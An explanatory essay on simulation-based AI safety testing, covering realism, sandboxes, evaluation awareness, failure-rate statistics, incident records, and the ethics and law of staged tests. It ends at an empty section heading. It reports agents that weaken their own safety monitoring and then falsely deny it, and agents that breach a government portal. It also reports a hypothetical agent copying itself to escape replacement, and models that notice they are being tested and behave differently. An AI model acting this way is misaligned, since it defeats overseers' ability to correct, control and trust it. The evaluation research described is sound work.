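# Why AI Safety Evaluation Relies on Simulated Tests, and How Far Their Results Can Be Trusted

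## What is simulation-based testing, and what are the alternatives?

Simulation-based testing puts an AI system in an artificial version of a risky situation to find out what it would do in a real one, without exposing anyone to the risk. Evaluators give the system a task and record its actions. Companies, government institutes and academic researchers use the method to test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser, a code terminal or email.

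*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an AI company that uses one of its own models as an office assistant. The agent writes code and runs experiments, and for that work it can read the company's email, messages and documents. It learns from an email that the company will replace it the next day with a version that has had more safety training. Because the agent can run code and has access to the file system, it could secretly copy itself to escape the replacement. Safety evaluations try to answer questions such as whether it would do so.

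The company would want to know before it granted such access. It cannot find out by reading the model's code, because a model's behaviour comes from training, and researchers do not yet understand the inner workings of models well enough to judge their safety by examining them. Someone therefore has to observe how the model behaves in some setting.

### Agents, capability and propensity

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Without a scaffold, a model can describe deleting a file but can't delete it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight", so there may be nobody checking each step. Deployment is the real use of a model by real users, as opposed to a test. The office assistant is deployed once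 the staff give it actual work, even if no outside customer ever sees it.

Testers can ask whether the assistant is able to copy itself, which is a question about capability, or whether it tends to do so when it has the chance, which is a question about propensity. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

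Capability is easier to test in an artificial setting than propensity. An evaluator can tell the agent to copy itself to another machine and see whether it succeeds. As long as the obstacles are as hard as real ones, it matters little whether the agent takes the machine to be real, unless the model holds back on purpose. An order would spoil a test of propensity, because the evaluator wants to know what the agent does without being told to. That may depend on details such as how urgent the task looks or who seems to be watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties propensity to "deployment conditions" and concludes that the less an organisation knows about the conditions its agent will meet, the more its evaluation must rely on capability alone.

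### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about the office agent could come from real use, from a real situation that somebody has staged, or from a simulation.

Watching real use means giving the assistant access to real users and files and monitoring it, so the consequences are real too. But the evidence comes only after release, when a bad answer has already done harm, and serious incidents are too few and too uneven to provide a basis for measurement.

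Staging the situation means leaving the agent in the real office, with its real permissions, and having a manager send the email about the replacement. The evaluator controls the timing and details while keeping the real setting. But if the agent takes the opportunity, its actions have real consequences, and a fraud or network attack would harm people who never agreed to take part.

A simulation offers the same control without harming anyone. An evaluator can run the office case a thousand times before release and change one sentence of the email between runs. But the evidence is less direct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses biological weapons as an example in an explainer on safety evaluations. No evaluator carries out a biological attack, so a test can measure only something intermediate, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the planning,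 and any conclusion about the attack itself must be inferred from that measurement.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list three further weaknesses of the usual pre-release tests: they cover too few of the uses that could bring out misbehaviour, they over-represent hard or hostile prompts, and models can often recognise them. Their remedy, which they tried at OpenAI, is to take conversations that real users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The method falls between monitoring and simulation because the users' messages are real but no user receives the new reply. It suits conversation better than work with tools, because the files and web pages that an agent would have consulted may have changed or may be inaccessible.

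### Degrees of realism

Evaluators can present the office case as anything from a paragraph of text to a working office. More realistic versions tend to be more expensive and more dangerous.

The easiest version to run is a written question. It tells the model that it is about to be replaced, points out that it could copy itself, and ends by asking, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast this with what an agent in the office would receive: lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a rival's product and a colleague's cheerful note about tomorrow's update. The agent would have to work out that the note concerned its own replacement, and nothing in the input would offer copying as an option. A model's answer to the question may therefore be weak evidence of how it would act in the office. They cite experiments in which models usually refused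 harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when running as agents. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is enough to make a questionnaire a poor substitute for watching an agent act.

In a simulated world, the agent takes actions, but on things that do not exist. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built one at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to test whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. A second language model, the simulator model, plays the human user and writes the result of every tool call. When the agent asks to open a file, the simulator model makes up the contents. Without guidance, a simulator model can invent suspiciously convenient tools or give obviously fake results, so the researchers copied the tools and working pattern of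 Claude Code, a real coding assistant. Other simulated worlds have contents prepared in advance. *APEX-Harm* (2026) places agents in a mock workplace with email, calendar, chat and between 115 and 328 files for each task. Its tasks build on assignments that bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers designed.

Some tests go a step further and run the agent on a real but isolated computer. The files and programs are real, and a delete command does delete files, but only on a machine that the evaluators can discard afterwards. Tests of hacking ability often use a cyber range, which is a network of such machines built for an agent to attack. These setups usually lack the rest of the world, especially the people in it.

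Evaluators can also test an agent on live inputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a shadow mode, in which the agent receives the real emails and documents of a working organisation while the surrounding software blocks everything the agent tries to send or change. Evaluators can then see the agent's first actions on real material, but not how anyone would have responded.

The alternative furthest from simulation is the monitored live trial. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access, storage and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, told an agent a secret and pressed it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after getting the researcher's approval twice,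 it wiped its own email set-up. This cut off its access to the account but left the message on the mail provider's server. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but then forwarded the whole email containing it. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Even this trial was partly artificial, since the agents ran on isolated virtual machines and the owner whose number leaked was an invented person.

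As that example suggests, a setting can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a work on how agents cope with unexpected changes to their environment, uses two five-point scales to rate realism. One rates whether the situation could plausibly arise, from "implausible" to a documented kind of failure. The other rates how faithfully the test reproduces the situation, from an incoherent imitation to a near-exact copy of the real mechanism. An email about a model's replacement might score high on plausibility but low on reproduction if the company's whole archive contained only three documents.

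A high rate of misconduct in a simulated test can depend a good deal on how the evaluators built the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of agents running on Google's Gemini models in which measured sabotage fell to near zero when evaluators made the settings more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave.

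### Sandboxes and simulations

Sandboxes and simulations serve different purposes, though writers on AI safety often mention them together. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. A simulation replaces the world the agent acts on.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how evaluators contain a model's actions. The model runs outside the sandbox. When it asks to execute code, the testing software passes the command into the sandbox, where the code runs away from sensitive systems and data. The institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation: restricting the tools the model may use, preventing it from breaking out into the computer that hosts the sandbox, and controlling its contact with outside networks, including the internet. An isolated sandbox may still hold a real operating system and real software. By contrast, when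 a simulator model writes every tool result, the agent's commands never run.

Many tests combine the two. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the agent works inside a sandbox with a real command line, file system and web browser. The websites it visits are local copies of real services for sharing files, managing code and tracking tasks, so nothing it posts reaches the public. Simulated colleagues answer its messages. In *Workerville* (2026), files, funds and secrets similarly sit in a sandbox, while a simulated user and co-workers talk to the agent. Only the agent under test can use tools, so evaluators can attribute any damage to it.

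The distinction matters because sandboxes and simulations fail differently. If a sandbox leaks, somebody can get hurt. The risk with a poor simulation is instead that it can give evaluators a wrong answer about the agent, even if the sandbox is perfectly sealed.

### Terms for judging a result

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real setting in the respects that affect the behaviour under study. For example, a test of how an agent handles customers needs simulated customers who behave like real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared language models playing shoppers with real people from four countries. The simulated shoppers were more polite and asked more questions, and the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper.

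External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same smart-home tasks in a simulator and on physical devices. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but a camera pointed at the real lamps recorded 42 failures, each shorter than a second. Researchers can seldom make this comparison for dangerous behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated none high on external validity. They suspect that responsible research may be unable to reach a high rating for the most dangerous properties.

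Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists expect people who score as extraverts on a questionnaire to behave like extraverts. Similarly, a test of whether a model understands its own situation has poor construct validity if the model can pass by reciting memorised facts about itself. A test with good construct validity may still lack external validity, which is the degree to which its results hold outside the test. For example, an agent might clearly commit sabotage in a mock office but never in a real one.

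Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The office agent would show it by leaving the files alone because it reasoned that the email about its replacement looked planted. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, that is weaker evidence that it will behave well in deployment, so *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats evaluation awareness as a problem of external validity.

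Simulation awareness is a model's recognition that the people, systems or tool results before it are not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated hacking exercises run by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Simulation awareness and suspicion of being tested do not always appear together. In *SayDo* (2026), which evaluated models that control robots, the models' visible reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single response and 6% of those in which the model kept acting on feedback. But the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs.

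Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of awareness because they can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, so the test understates the danger. A model that believes its targets are fictional may attack them more freely than it would attack real people, so the test overstates the danger.

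## Why can evaluators not learn enough from real incidents?

Evidence from real use avoids both of these biases because the people and systems the agent deals with are real. But the failures that worry evaluators most are rare, and measuring a rare failure takes an enormous number of uses. Even a long record without failures supports only a limited claim about safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent has come through its first n uses without a failure, and that every use carries the same unknown probability of failure, p. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows, so a clean record is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the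 95% upper bound, and it solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 3%, and a thousand suggest a rate below about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these results alone cannot show that.

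Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so evaluators who checked all of it would have about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of finding at least one. If they found none, they could claim only that the rate was below 3 in a million, which is thirty times the true rate. To lower that bound to one in 10 million, they would need 30 million conversations without a failure. If they found one failure, the bound for n conversations would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need 47 million.

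The calculation also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If they miss half, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures they would notice, so the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n. Assuming that the conversations are independent is generous too. A thousand conversations in which one company's staff ask for the same monthly summary provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials.

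Evaluators need fewer conversations if they know which ones are more likely to contain misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling those conversations, then correcting for the distortion. If every catastrophic failure fell within a known 1% of conversations, for example, the rate inside that group would be one in 100,000, and 300,000 conversations from the group without a failure would provide as much evidence as 30 million drawn from all conversations. The smaller sample would not be enough if some of the failures occurred outside the group. Williams and colleagues also point out that the approach would miss dangers that come from a new model's new abilities, if older conversations give the model little reason to use them.

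### From aircraft software to driverless cars

Safety engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents became a concern. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

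Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method practical, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rarer ones take longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for a program whose failure rate had dropped with each repair. The program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) imagined an observer with no prior opinion of a program who watches it run for some time without failing. For that observer, the odds are even that the program will run for as long again before its first failure. Even odds of another billion hours without failure therefore require having already watched the program run for a billion hours without failing. An observer who starts out confident can claim more,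 but the extra confidence comes from the starting belief, which needs its own justification.

The argument reached a wider public through driverless cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers. Driving in the United States then resulted in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distance required depends on which of these outcomes the test measures and how much it has to show.

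| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the cars never fail | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

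The first row uses the rule of three. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and roughly 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. The second row assumes about 96 observed failures, the number needed to estimate a rate within 20%. At that precision, estimating the rate of Williams and colleagues' once-in-10-million failure would take 960 million conversations. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation.

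Ten years later, the evidence for driverless cars is strong for common crashes but still thin for the worst ones. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. By the standards in the table, Waymo's total mileage is more than enough to assess injuries, but for deaths alone it falls just short of even the first row, which applies only if nobody dies. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 270 million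 miles.

Over the 5.4 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The robotaxis had none, as ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* notes, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. By contrast, Waymo's 86% reduction in injury crashes of all kinds in Atlanta was statistically significant. The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drive, and analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

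One objection to this reasoning is that it treats a car or a program as if nobody knew anything about it except its record. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. This framing is fairer, but it helps less than one might hope. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Car makers can at least start from engineering knowledge of brakes and sensors, while evaluators of language models have no comparable knowledge.

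Faster computers let engineers simulate far more tests than before. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted this change in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, when they revisited their argument after twenty years. They wrote that once the number of trials is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result can be trusted. The same holds for AI agents. With enough money, an evaluator can run a simulated office 30 million times, but the rule of three then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated office.

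### What makes AI models harder to measure

For ordinary faults, AI companies are better placed than car makers to learn from real use, because a popular chatbot can hold 30 million conversations far faster than a fleet of cars can drive 275 million miles. Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened in about 35 of every 100,000 responses, so a sample of a few hundred thousand responses is enough to measure the rate well.

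Most of those conversations are irrelevant to serious harm by agents. To learn whether an office agent would copy itself to escape replacement, evaluators need cases in which an agent had access to the file system and learned that the company was about to replace it. There may have been only a few hundred of these. A billion requests for recipes don't increase the number of relevant trials, because they give the agent neither a motive nor a means to copy itself. And if a model misbehaved only when it judged that it could succeed, its clean record in low-stakes work would be weak evidence of how it would act with wider access.

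An unreleased model has no track record, but the company needs evidence to decide whether to release it. Williams and colleagues reject letting the model work on live systems for a while before release, because the harms the evaluation is meant to forecast, such as leaks of sensitive information or damaging changes, could then happen during the evaluation.

The previous model's record would give the company only limited evidence about a new one. Models are replaced quickly. The four OpenAI releases that Williams and colleagues studied fell between August 2025 and March 2026, so by the time a model has built up a useful record, its successor may already be in service. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if n products from the same process have all met a standard, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the process, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four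 safe models in a row would therefore leave a one-in-six chance that the fifth is unsafe. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

Updating a model already in use causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A company that retrains its agent after every incident keeps pushing its count of failure-free running time back towards zero, even if each round of training makes the agent safer.

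The work people give a model also changes. Williams and colleagues list causes including new applications, world events, new connections to outside tools, changes to privacy rules and seasonal patterns. In their data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although some of the variation may have come from adjustments by OpenAI, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. For agents, the most important change is probably in permissions. A firm that has let an agent read email for six months without trouble may decide to let it send payments, but the agent's record with email is weak evidence of how it will handle payments.

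### The incident record in late 2026

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group news stories about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news coverage. Both cover a wide range of events, from faked videos to driverless car crashes. Only a small share of the entries in such databases involve AI agents that took harmful actions nobody had asked for.

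Companies' own disclosures come closer to what evaluators of agents need. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

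In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

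These cases prove that agents can misbehave outside the laboratory, but evaluators can learn much less from them about how likely the next agent is to do something similar or worse.

### Why a growing list gives no rate

A rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from a million agent sessions, agents misbehaved about once in 53,000 sessions; if they came from a billion, about once in 53 million. The list of cases doesn't show which rate is right. A rise from 19 cases to 40 would also be hard to interpret, because the agents might have become worse or people might have used them twice as much.

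If the 19 cases were a complete count from a known number of sessions, evaluators could estimate the rate to within a factor of two despite sampling error, because the usual 95% interval would run from about 11 to 30 expected cases. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the count is complete, and the company may not know either.

Even car crashes, which leave wreckage and insurance claims, often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from the 190 reported per 100 million miles to 382. An agent's misconduct may leave only a line in a log that nobody reads. If the agent that denied weakening its monitoring had been more convincing, its case might not have made the list. Records of detected incidents therefore under-represent concealment, which is among the behaviours evaluators most want to measure. The public databases have a different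 bias, towards visible harm that somebody has already traced to an AI system, because they depend largely on journalists.

An organization that detects an incident must then decide whether to disclose it. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will have a longer list of incidents than a rival that does neither, so ranking companies by published incidents could reward the less careful one. Disclosure can also be slow. A count of Australian public-sector incidents made in July or August 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach.

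Incidents are also hard to combine because they involve different models with different tools and permissions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that results from one environment could not predict those in another. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files and an agent that enters a government portal may have little in common, even if the same company made both. Some incidents also occur during safety tests rather than ordinary use. These should be counted separately, since testers often put agents under unusual pressure or remove their safeguards. An evaluator may therefore have only one or two incidents that resemble the deployment in question.

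With so few cases, sampling error becomes serious. Even when the number of sessions is known, a single severe incident is compatible with underlying rates that differ by a factor of more than 200. No cases have been recorded of the gravest outcomes, such as an agent helping to cause mass casualties. The rule of three could turn that zero into an upper bound on the rate, but it requires the number of real occasions on which an agent could have contributed to such an attack, which is unknown and probably small.

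### What incidents can show

There is a reasonable case for giving incidents more weight than this suggests. They are the only evidence about serious harm that is free of the artefacts of simulation. The Medicare portal was real, not something a simulator model invented or an evaluator designed to tempt an agent. A critic of simulated testing would find it much harder to dismiss a breach that a government has had to deal with than an agent's sabotage in a mock office, which can be called contrived. Real use also reveals failures that nobody had thought to test for. The browser habit, for example, first appeared in ChatGPT with an earlier model, GPT-5.1, and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the releases they studied.

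This argument is right about what can happen, since one well-documented incident is enough to refute the claim that agents never do such things outside a test. An incident can also show which permission the agent used, which instruction it misread and which safeguard failed to stop it. Evaluators can then build those details into a simulation. But known incidents are a selective sample, because evaluators see only those that were detected and disclosed. An absence of incidents is also poor evidence of safety, because seeing no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which can be estimated with the rule of three.

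Better reporting would remove some of these limits. The Waymo comparisons are possible because the company publishes its mileage, reports crashes to federal safety authorities, and can compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. It charts injury and airbag results only for cities where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. For agents, the nearest equivalent to mileage would be a published count of sessions by type of permission, such as sessions in which an agent could send email, move money or change access rights. Each incident report would need to include the model version, the tools involved, and whether a person, a monitoring system or the victim discovered the problem. A deadline for telling those affected would shorten delays like Australia's.

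Companies could also estimate how much they miss by having reviewers closely read a random sample of sessions. If the reviewers read 100,000 sessions and found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the rate of misbehaviour that a close reader can recognise below 3 in 100,000. Such a review would be useful for common failures and would show whether the automatic monitors were catching most of them. Companies would still learn almost nothing about the catastrophic failure in the earlier example, which is 300 times rarer than that bound.

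Near misses could add more cases, since they are more common than disasters. Road safety researchers can learn from airbag deployments because minor and severe crashes often have the same causes, such as speed or inattention. Whether this approach works for agents depends on the type of failure. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake and one that deletes a backup to hide what it has done may look alike in a table of incidents, but if careless deletions became rarer, evaluators would still know little about how often to expect deliberate ones.

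## Why can harmful situations not be staged in the real world?

If there are too few serious incidents to learn from, evaluators could try to cause some, for example by staging the office agent's replacement in the real office. This is often acceptable for minor failures, but staging the failures that worry evaluators most would give an agent a real chance to hurt people who never agreed to take part.

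### The argument against staging

A test of harmful behaviour measures an agent's attempts to do harm, whereas harm to a patient in a drug trial is an unwanted side effect, and doctors stop the treatment when they see it. If an agent is prone to blackmail, a staged test reveals this only when the agent threatens somebody, so a test that is better at bringing out the behaviour also hurts more people.

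Evaluators could block the threat before it reaches anyone. That removes most of the danger, but the situation stops being real once they step in. The intended victim never replies, so evaluators can't learn whether the agent would have backed down, apologised or made a worse threat.

The people at risk are mostly outsiders. A company can agree to give an agent free access to its own files, but it can't consent on behalf of a client whose records are in them. Asking the client for consent may also spoil the test, because people treat a fraudulent email differently when they expect it.

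Some damage is also permanent. The social security number that leaked in the trial by Shapira and colleagues belonged to an invented person, but nobody could have taken a real one back from those who had read it. Other damage spreads before anyone notices it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with simulated tools in which an agent closes out a building permit although a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. In a real permit office, people might have moved into the building before anyone found the mistake.

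Repeating the test would add to the harm. By the rule of three, evaluators need 3,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent misbehaves less than once in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 100, they could expect 30 incidents in that many trials. They would surely stop after the first few, but by then they would have hurt several people and would still have only a rough estimate of the rate. Comparing two models, or two wordings of the manager's email, would require a new set of trials.

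### Consent, proportionate risk and fair selection

Rules for research on people have dealt with similar problems since the 1940s. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, required voluntary consent. It also ruled out experiments that the researchers expect to cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the researchers are also the subjects. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these principles require informed consent, risks in proportion to the benefits, and fair selection of the people who bear the risks.

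The victims of a staged test of a dangerous agent have not consented to it. The benefit may be large, but researchers could get much of it from a simulation, so the extra risk is hard to justify. A less obvious problem is that the selection of victims is unfair. The easiest people to reach with a staged scam are members of open online forums or elderly people with listed telephone numbers, while the benefits go mainly to the AI company and its customers.

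US federal rules do, however, allow a review board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare. Social scientists have long relied on similar reasoning. To measure racial discrimination in hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The employers had not agreed to take part, but each lost only a few minutes. An evaluator could use the same reasoning to defend a staged test of whether an agent is rude to strangers, but a staged test of blackmail would not meet the minimal-risk condition, however valuable its results were.

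### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A case that came to light in 2025 shows how people react when researchers skip consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive the models would be when people did not know they were arguing with a machine. The forum suited this purpose because its users publicly award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

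Some of the AI-run accounts claimed personal experience that no model could have. One posed as a male victim of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some of the comments, a second model read a user's earlier posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first could tailor its argument. The model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

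The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before it was posted, that the question was important, and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

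Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. The researchers decided not to publish.

Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. If that figure is right, it is evidence that would be hard to get from a simulation, because the users held real opinions and had no reason to please an experimenter. But in the real setting, the researchers could not check that everyone who replied was a person, or follow up with users to find out whether their opinions had changed. And because the study remained unpublished, other researchers could never examine a full account of its methods.

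The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question on the same forum without deceiving anybody. It had collected existing posts, had its models write replies in private, and paid people to judge how persuasive the replies were. That method measures how persuasive raters find an argument, which is slightly different from whether it changes someone's mind. The Zurich team would have had a stronger case if they had first shown that this difference mattered.

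### Laws on computer intrusion

Criminal law, as well as ethics, limits how evaluators can test whether an agent would break into a computer system. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Evaluators who launched an agent at a stranger's server would probably fit that description, even though the agent issued the commands.

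Under both laws, legality depends on permission, so security companies get written consent from a network's owner before they test it. An evaluator can do the same, or build a network for the test. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy covers only research designed to avoid harm to the public, and it does not prevent the owner of a damaged system from suing.

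Agents complicate real-world tests because they choose their own route. A human tester with permission to attack one company's network usually knows where that network ends. An agent told to find a way in might go through a supplier's server, which the company had no right to authorize. Whether the evaluator intended that intrusion is a harder legal question, but the supplier's server would have been broken into either way. In July 2026, safety tests did reach real people and systems.

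### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing AI on the public. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions (annotated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). *Article 60* sets the conditions for such tests of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes tools for recruitment and credit scoring.

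The company must submit a plan to the national authority and get it approved. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan is approved automatically unless national law rules that out. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company is liable for any damage. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test.

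Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, specifies that they must first receive clear information about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Article 60 makes one exception, for law enforcement systems where seeking consent would prevent the test. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects.

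These rules are in force. Article 60 originally covered only the uses on the act's list of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, recently extended it to AI systems in certain products already covered by EU product legislation. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and the wider testing rules have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products.

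Article 60 would not govern every test of an agent, because a general office assistant may not count as high-risk. Nor did the legislators write it for staged misconduct. The act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system "for its intended purpose", which for an office assistant does not include blackmailing staff. Still, the conditions are a useful guide to what a careful legislature will accept. Evaluators could meet them when testing whether a recruitment tool ranks candidates fairly, because a person can overrule the ranking, but not when testing whether an agent would leak those candidates' medical records, because nobody can reverse a leak.

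### How SafeSearch replaced a real attack with a simulated one

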